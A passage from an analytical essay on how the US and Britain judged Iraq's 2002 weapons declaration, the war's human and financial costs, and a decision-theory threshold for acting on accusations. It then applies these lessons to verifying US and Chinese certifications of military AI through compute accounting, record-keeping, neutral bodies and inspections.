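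Spaniel, then a doctoral student, objected that this leaves out much of what inspectors do. They put the easiest sites off limits, so a secret programme becomes slower and more expensive, and a promise not to build one becomes easier to believe. He also argued that Iraq became much more cooperative in February 2003, once American troops had massed in Kuwait, and that Washington ignored the change.

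Debs and Monteiro replied that he had relied on Hans Blix's memoir, and that Blix's reports at the time were more ambiguous than the memoir. They added that even if the United States had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programmes, the fear of missing a future programme might have been enough to cause war. If so, believing the declaration would not have prevented the invasion.

Debs and Monteiro's theory fits some of the facts badly. It is about nuclear weapons, and inspectors had checked the nuclear part of the declaration more successfully than the rest. Iraq had also acknowledged in the declaration that its nuclear programme had been dismantled, and the Americans had not believed it, but Debs and Monteiro wrote that Saddam refused to acknowledge this.

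### How much the verdict changed

Each explanation puts a different price on the mistake about the declaration.

| Explanation of the war | When the decision came | What a correct reading of the declaration would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons were a pretext | Between late 2001 and summer 2002 | Little in Washington, though Britain might have found it harder to join |
| Fear of weapons | January 2003 | Possibly whether the United States invaded at all |
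| Uncertainty about secret programmes | No particular date | Little, unless Washington also trusted inspectors to catch a later violation |
| Deep pessimism about Iraq | Gradually, during 2002 | Perhaps the timing, or the number of allies |

In Britain the verdict was not enough to justify war. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, told an American official in mid-December that the British government would need "clear evidence beyond an audit of the Iraqi declaration". On 30 December the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, proposed to Colin Powell a "plan B" of postponing military action on the grounds that inspections and the threat of force were already containing Saddam.

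Blair did not take up the idea. By 4 January he had concluded that war was likely and that Britain should fully support the United States if it could not be avoided. On 26 January he argued in a television interview that inspectors did not need to find weapons, because a failure to cooperate fully would be reason enough for war. The December verdict on the declaration helped him make this case. He told Blix on 20 February that Iraq could have used the declaration to signal a change of heart. The inspectors' failure to find weapons therefore weakened the argument for war less than it should have. The Iraq Inquiry found that the United States alone had set the timetable and that the invasion, when it came, was "not a last resort".

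The belief that Iraq had weapons mattered much more than the judgment on its declaration. If Washington had called the declaration incomplete and unverified, it might still have invaded in March. If its intelligence agencies had said in October that Iraq might well have disarmed, Bush would have found it much harder to win support in Congress, as would Blair in Parliament. *The Icarus Trap*, Stieb's 2024 review in War on the Rocks, accepts that American leaders might have avoided war if they had known for certain that Iraq had no weapons. But it argues that by 2003 they had made it impossible for Iraq to convince them. The harm done by the war is therefore an upper limit on the harm done by misjudging the declaration, and nobody can calculate the true share.

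### The dead and the money

*Was the Iraq War a Foreseeable Blunder?* (Schoenfeld, 2023) puts American military deaths at nearly 5,000. The Pentagon's count is about 4,500, and allied deaths bring the coalition's total to about 4,800. The New Statesman reports that 179 British troops died and cites the Iraq Inquiry's figure of at least 150,000 Iraqi dead.

Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely because researchers used different methods. Iraq Body Count, a project that collects reports of individual civilian deaths, had recorded just under 50,000 by mid-2006. Such a count misses deaths that nobody reported. Surveys avoid this problem by asking a sample of households who has died, but a small error in the sample becomes a large one when researchers scale it up to the whole country. The best-known surveys are the Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries carried out with the World Health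 Organization, and two by university researchers, published in the journals The Lancet (2006) and PLOS Medicine (2013).

| Survey | Period | Households | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Family Health Survey | March 2003 – June 2006 | 9,345 | 151,000 violent deaths | 104,000–223,000 |
| The Lancet | March 2003 – July 2006 | 1,849 | 655,000 excess deaths | 393,000–943,000 |
| PLOS Medicine | March 2003 – June 2011 | 2,000 | 405,000 excess deaths | 48,000–751,000 |

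Excess deaths are those above the number expected from the pre-war death rate, so they include people who died because hospitals or water supplies failed. Counting these deaths explains only a little of the gap between the first two surveys, since the Lancet team attributed about 600,000 of the deaths it estimated to violence. Critics questioned how the Lancet team's interviewers had chosen households. The Iraq Family Health Survey had a far larger sample, but its interviewers could not reach the most dangerous areas, and some families may have been reluctant to talk to them because they worked for the government. 150,000 deaths is a cautious minimum, and several hundred thousand is plausible. Insurgents and militias did much of the killing.

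The Congressional Research Service put American spending on the war at $815 billion up to 2014. In 2023 the Costs of War project at Brown University estimated $1.8 trillion for Iraq and Syria, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' care to 2050. Its estimates are higher partly because they include interest on borrowing and the later campaign against Islamic State. Britain spent at least £9.2 billion.

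On 13 December 2002, during the argument over the declaration, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee warned that an American-led attack and occupation could draw large numbers of people to Islamist extremism over the next five years. Islamic State later grew out of the branch of al-Qaeda that formed in occupied Iraq.

### Later warnings that people doubted

On 29 August 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion preparing for air strikes on Syria, eight days after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The Joint Intelligence Committee had judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. The Prime Minister, David Cameron, acknowledged in the debate that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. UN inspectors confirmed in September that sarin had been used, but had no mandate to say who had used it.

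This is fairly good evidence that the mistake of 2002 made a sound warning less persuasive, but it does not show that Iraq decided the vote. Many members of Parliament also doubted that air strikes would achieve anything, or feared joining a civil war, and a change of seven votes would have reversed the result.

The evidence from Ukraine is weaker. In early 2022 the United States published unusually detailed intelligence that Russia was about to invade. Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, acknowledged to the Security Council on 17 February that some people doubted it because earlier American intelligence had proved wrong. Russia invaded a week later. France had also doubted the intelligence, but its most senior general said afterwards that French analysts had thought a conquest would not be worth it for Russia. They would probably have misjudged Russia's intentions even without the Iraq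 War. Britain had been as wrong as the United States about Iraq, yet it issued the same warnings.

### Did other governments learn not to disarm?

Critics of the war often claim that it taught other governments that disarming and telling the truth would not keep them safe. In April 2003, North Korea's foreign ministry argued that accepting disarmament through inspection had helped bring on the war in Iraq. But North Korea had expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, before the invasion, so the ministry may have been justifying a choice the government had already made.

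Other governments seemed to draw the opposite lesson. In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors verify it. American intelligence later judged that Iran had halted its work on nuclear weapons in autumn 2003. Both governments had other motives, such as Libya's wish to escape sanctions, and the timing alone does not prove that what happened in Iraq influenced them. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has since cited Libya alongside Iraq. Libya supports North Korea's argument better than Iraq does, because Gaddafi had disarmed in front of inspectors.

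Iraq's experience of sanctions supports the claim as a point about incentives, but there is little direct evidence that any government kept or built weapons because of how the United States treated Iraq's declaration.

### When an accusation justifies action

Decision theory offers a simple way to compare a false alarm with a missed violation. Suppose there is a probability *p* that an accusation is true. Acting on a false accusation costs *F*, and failing to act on a true one costs *M*. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected loss from not acting is *p* × *M*. Acting is better only if

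*p > F / (F + M)*

*M* must be calculated carefully, because acting on a true accusation also does harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden weapons would do 80 units of harm and a war to remove them would do 60. If there are no weapons, the war does 60 units of harm and prevents none, so *F* is 60. If there are weapons, the war prevents 80 units of harm but does 60, so *M* is only 20. The threshold is 60 ÷ (60 + 20), or 75 per cent.

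Now suppose the response is to demand more inspections, which would do 1 unit of harm whether or not the weapons exist and prevent 20 units if they do. *F* is 1, *M* is 19, and the threshold is 5 per cent. An analyst who was 55 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons, as in the earlier example, should therefore have supported inspections and opposed an invasion.

The rule also provides a test of the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which Debs and Monteiro describe as treating unlikely catastrophes as if they were certain. Acting at a probability of 1 per cent makes sense only if *M* is at least 99 times *F*. If *F* is 150,000 deaths, *M* must be nearly 15 million, far more than one nuclear bomb in a city would be likely to kill. If officials expected 5,000 deaths, *M* would need to be only about 500,000. By underestimating how many people the war would kill, they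 also lowered the amount of proof they seemed to need.

The rule's biggest weakness is that it allows only two choices, to act now or never. In March 2003 governments could also continue inspections. In the earlier example, the war does 60 units of harm and the weapons would do 80. If the probability of weapons is 80 per cent, it is above the threshold and the rule favours war. But a few more months of inspections might do only 2 units of harm and have an even chance of finding any weapons that exist.

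Of 100 such cases, 80 have weapons, and inspectors find them in 40. They find nothing in the other 60, but 40 of those also have weapons, so the probability of weapons falls from 80 to 67 per cent. That is below the threshold, so the government should no longer invade.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Invade now | 60 |
| Never invade | 64 |
| Inspect, then invade only if inspectors find weapons | 58 |
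| Inspect, and let inspectors destroy what they find at a cost of 5 | 36 |

Waiting is slightly better than invading at once even if every discovery leads to war, and much better if inspectors can destroy what they find, as they were doing with Iraq's Al Samoud missiles. This assumes that the extra months count as a loss of 2 units. Keeping a large army in the Gulf was expensive, so the loss could have been larger. At 5 units, waiting would be worse than invading at once if every discovery led to war, but still far better if inspectors could destroy what they found.

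### Could a missed violation have been worse?

Supporters of the war argued that it could. "The risks of inaction are far greater than the risk of action," Cheney said in August 2002. In October, Bush warned that final proof might come as a mushroom cloud. Blair told Parliament on 18 December that if Saddam defied the UN and nothing happened, the whole world would notice. Saddam hoped to rebuild some of his weapons after sanctions ended, so *M* has to include what Iraq might have done later as well as what it had in 2002.

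This is a serious argument for keeping up the pressure on Iraq, but a weaker one for invading. The most frightening danger was a nuclear weapon, and by March 2003 the evidence for a nuclear programme was poor. Another fear was that Iraq would arm terrorists. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the Joint Intelligence Committee had found no credible evidence in November 2001 that Iraq was doing so, and thought it might use its weapons in terrorist attacks only if the regime was close to collapse. On 13 December 2002 the committee added that political upheaval in a country like Iraq could put parts of its weapons programmes within al-Qaeda's reach. If Iraq had been hiding weapons, an invasion could therefore have caused the disaster its supporters wanted to prevent.

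Cheney was also comparing war with inaction, which nobody on the Security Council was proposing. On 24 February 2003 France, Germany and Russia proposed disarming Iraq through continued inspections, much as Straw had suggested to Powell eight weeks earlier.

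## Judging a rival's certification of its military AI

Iraq had to admit inspectors because it had lost a war and the Security Council could threaten it with another. Nobody can put the United States or China in that position, and neither is likely to let the other's experts examine its military AI. If they agreed on limits, each could instead issue a certification, a formal assurance that its own authorities had checked its systems against those limits. The other would have to decide whether to believe it, much as Washington and London had to judge Iraq's declaration, but without inspectors like UNMOVIC's to visit the sites.

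*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an international body certify whether countries' own AI rules meet common standards. A state that certified its own military AI would remove that outside check. In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call any system that relies on national authorities "indirect verification". They expect a state under scrutiny to prefer indirect verification because it protects secrets, and the state doing the checking to want direct access because that gives more reliable information. They found that states generally apply their own interpretations of the rules on AI weapons, and that outsiders can see very little of how they do it.

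### An agreement without a text

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Voice of America reported that month that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work, and described it as covering major military decisions, which is narrower than Bessent's "any".

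A person could be "involved" by approving each target, by switching on a weapon that then chooses its own targets, or by watching a screen with the power to intervene. A government could honestly certify that it met one of these standards, and a rival with a stricter one in mind could call the certificate false. The two governments would have no agreed text to interpret, whereas the lawyers in 2002 were arguing over one word in paragraph 4 of resolution 1441.

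### What a certificate could assert

Developers create an AI model by training it, which means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips for weeks or months. A certificate could cover the training, the finished model or the weapon that uses it.

| A state certifies that | What a rival could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeded an agreed size | Chip counts, power use, activity logs, reruns of sample work | Undeclared data centres |
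| A person must approve each strike by a certain weapon | The weapon's circuits, and its logs after use | Later software changes, or a remote computer that gives the approval |
| A model passed agreed safety tests | The same tests, rerun on a secure computer | Whether the armed forces use that model |
| It has deleted a banned model | Almost nothing | Other copies |
| Its own authority carried out the required checks | Paperwork and interviews with staff | Whether the checks were any good |

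Claims about large data centres can be checked against the most evidence. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on these centres after about five years of serious effort, though not today. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI weapons, partly because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it.

The weapons are also easy to change. Inspectors could examine a drone's circuits and confirm that its AI cannot fire, but a remote automated system could then send the firing signal. Relying on a remote signal would still limit the drone, since an enemy can jam the link. The drone's owner could also load a different model after inspectors had confirmed which one it carried. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) raises the same problem.

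*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how Cold War inspectors told apart two similar Soviet missiles, only one of them banned, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI model will do something harmful. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that the science of testing models is still young. A state could therefore truthfully certify that a dangerous model had passed its tests.

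### A compute balance

The size of a training run is one of the easier claims to check, but checking it can create the same accounting problem that Iraq had. Researchers call the method compute accounting. Like the material balance for chemical weapons, it subtracts what a state can explain from the total:

*unaccounted-for computing = what the chips did − what the logs explain*

The following numbers are illustrative. A state has 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) it gets 40 per cent of that from them:

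*100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations*

If the logs account for 95 per cent of this work, the missing 5 per cent is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations in its most heavily regulated class. The Act does not apply to purely military systems, and the European Commission can change the threshold, so it is only a yardstick here. A rival could truthfully say that the missing computing "could have" trained a model above that threshold, but a logging server that failed for four and a half days would leave the same gap.

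A gap can appear even when no record is missing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain that a chip's useful output can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its maximum, and that no simple measurement reveals it. One solution is to count the hours the chips ran and assume that the owner used them efficiently. This stops a cheat from hiding work by being more efficient than the verifier expected, but it penalises an honest state that uses its chips less efficiently.

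If the verifier assumed 50 per cent efficiency, a level that developers commonly reach in training, but the state in the example managed only 40, a fifth of the state's chip-hours would look unexplained even though it had logged everything it did. At the assumed efficiency, those hours represent 7.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly eight times the European figure. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of efficiency or helping the state to run its chips better. Rivals may dislike the second option because it means handing over technical knowledge.

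Electricity meters are of limited help. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the power use of Nvidia's A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work the readings could not rule out. In the worst case it was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. With the strictest additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work, it fell to about 6 per cent. If that held for the cluster in the example, 6 per cent of its full capacity would be more than 4 × 10^25 operations, still above the European figure.

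The balance can also clear a state if the limit is high enough. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre can be shown to have too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. With a limit of 10^26 operations, which the United States briefly used as a reporting threshold, the 5 per cent gap in the example would be less than a sixth of what a violation needs. But a state with ten such clusters would reach that limit with a gap of just over 3 per cent. Negotiators therefore need to know how large the accounting error is before they choose the limit.

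### What researchers say about false accusations

Recent research on verifying AI agreements concentrates on catching cheats and contains little about accusing an honest state. The executive summary of Scher and Thiergart's report describes verification as typically a matter of detecting violations, and does not discuss mistaken findings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists as a limitation that it does not cover what happens after a violation is detected. It also lists as a limitation that it does not cover how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is the problem of judging a rival's certification.

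Harack and colleagues get closer to the question. They point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a lot of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. They also ask how certain a verifier must be, but leave the answer to politicians. In their account, verification supports cooperation because each side can detect and punish the other's cheating. This works only if detection is accurate, because a false alarm triggers the same punishment and gives the punished state less reason to keep complying.

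Baker and colleagues discuss the problem most directly. They include the frequency of false alarms among their criteria for judging a method, and suggest how to handle ambiguous findings. If a state refuses to cooperate, they write, it could be presumed to have broken the main rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the refusal could be treated as a separate, procedural violation. The second approach is safer because a state may have other reasons to refuse. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly to protect himself from coups, and a military could refuse access to its AI for ordinary security reasons.

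Routine reporting would produce false alarms even if each check were fairly reliable. Suppose a state has ten data centres that report four times a year, and the verifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest reports. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would then be 87 per cent (1 − 0.95^40). Both governments should expect false alarms and decide in advance how to respond.

### How far the comparison with Iraq holds

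Some claims about AI would be harder to check than Iraq's. In 2003 Iraq could dig up a firing range and show inspectors pieces of the bombs it had destroyed. A deleted model leaves no physical remains to test, and a state that erases one copy in front of witnesses may have another elsewhere.

Chips are easier to track than anthrax because they are physical objects and, as Harack and colleagues note, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the equipment needed to make the most advanced ones. But a count of known chips misses any that a state has smuggled or made in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* cites evidence that other states could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though it warns that this figure rests on one study. At the speed and efficiency assumed in the example, 10,000 chips would perform more than 10^25 operations in about a month.

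The politics differ even more. Iraq was a defeated state under sanctions, with no right to inspect anyone else. AI rivals are peers, so each would submit certificates as well as judge them. This should discourage them from setting standards of proof that no honest state could meet. A false accusation is also less likely to end in invasion when the accused can retaliate, but it could still wreck the agreement and restart an arms race.

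Peers can also refuse inspections for much longer. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts, and the first agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying. These methods are less useful for AI. A satellite image can show a data centre's size, but not what its chips are computing.

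### Keeping records from the start

By 2002 Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that could have supported its declaration. States that have not yet agreed limits on military AI can still preserve their evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record an AI cluster's data traffic as raw evidence of what the cluster did. The method does not address undeclared computers. Storage should not be an obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data for checks would add around 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model.

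A state could keep these records secret for years and still let its rival detect any later changes to them. It would give the rival a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from each file that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Later the rival could choose files at random to check on a secure computer. If 5 per cent of the files were false and the rival checked 60, it would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false file (1 − 0.95^60). Harack and colleagues describe a similar proposal for weapons, in which a military commits to its logs during a conflict and lets a neutral party analyse them afterwards. They are unsure whether governments would tolerate even delayed disclosure.

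### Agreeing what counts as proof

Even if both sides committed to keeping records, they would still have to agree on how large a gap is acceptable. Before the agreement took effect, they could measure the normal error by running the accounting on data centres whose work they both already knew. They could then write down that error, the size of gap that a state must explain and the evidence that would count as an explanation. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", and argued that the missile treaty under debate was still verifiable enough.

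They should also allow a verdict of "unverified", separate from "false" and "incomplete". For example, the AI company Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim.

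That judgment was about the company's evidence, and a claim with poor support can still be true. A government that made the same distinction in December 2002 could have said that Iraq's evidence was poor without saying that Iraq had weapons.

METR's review is an imperfect model for rival states because Anthropic chose to share non-public material with METR, while a military would share much less with a foreign power. The less it shared, the more often an honest reviewer would have to answer "unverified".

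### A neutral body and a way to challenge

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China each run its own verification, using declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Each government would probably trust its own analysts, but the two agencies could interpret the same gap in the evidence differently, especially if one already believed the other country was cheating.

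Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides would inspect and control together. One side could test the other's model there without seeing the model itself. They think construction could begin now, but the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. If automated tests could not settle a dispute, human assessors might examine the secret data and then live apart from most of society for a time, so that they could not pass it on.

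A neutral body would not be enough by itself. UNMOVIC told the Security Council in December 2002 that it could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's main claim, and the American government announced the same day that Iraq was in material breach. The parties could also promise to take any accusation to the neutral body first and to wait a fixed time for its finding.

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to an ambiguous result. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive access, have some computing clusters switched off during the investigation, or impose part of a penalty. This order is sensible because a logging failure or a wrong efficiency estimate should be discovered at one of the milder steps. They also recommend a standing commission of experts, which earlier arms control agreements used to sort out misunderstandings.

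The draft treaty also provides for challenge inspections. A state that relied on secret intelligence could name a site without revealing its source, and lodge a sealed note of what it expected inspectors to find. If repeated visits found nothing, the notes would make it harder to explain away the failures, as British officials did in early 2003. Inspectors could start with simple visits, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, but it cites a judgment that the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

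### Would leniency reward cheating?

A state that knew a 5 per cent gap would be accepted could create one on purpose. In the example, it would gain 1.6 × 10^25 operations every 90 days, or more than 6 × 10^25 in a year, and could use them all for one model. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a state from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one.

This objection is strong against ignoring gaps but weaker against a verdict of "unverified", which can have consequences. A partial penalty would fall on honest and dishonest states alike. The verifier could instead respond with more inspections and more detailed logging, and allow a smaller gap next time. An honest state would lose some time and secrecy, but a cheating state could no longer use the gap to hide violations.

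The verifier could also look at gaps over several years. Random errors go both ways, so an honest state should sometimes log more computing than its chips could have done, just as Iraq's records showed more sarin destroyed than made. If errors in either direction are equally likely, an honest state has a 1 in 256 chance of logging too little computing eight quarters in a row. But a wrong efficiency estimate could produce the same pattern, so such a run would justify an investigation but not a finding of guilt.

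Speed is a harder problem, because a state can copy a finished model and put it to use in much less time than the weeks inspectors had to destroy Iraq's illegal missiles. If the evidence suggested that a banned training run was under way, the run could end before a full investigation did. Switching off the suspect clusters would stop the run, though not any work on undeclared chips. The rule for weighing false alarms against missed violations requires much less proof for a pause than for an attack, because a cluster's owner can switch it back on. A pause could still be very expensive, and the agreement could require the accuser to pay compensation if the suspicion proved wrong.
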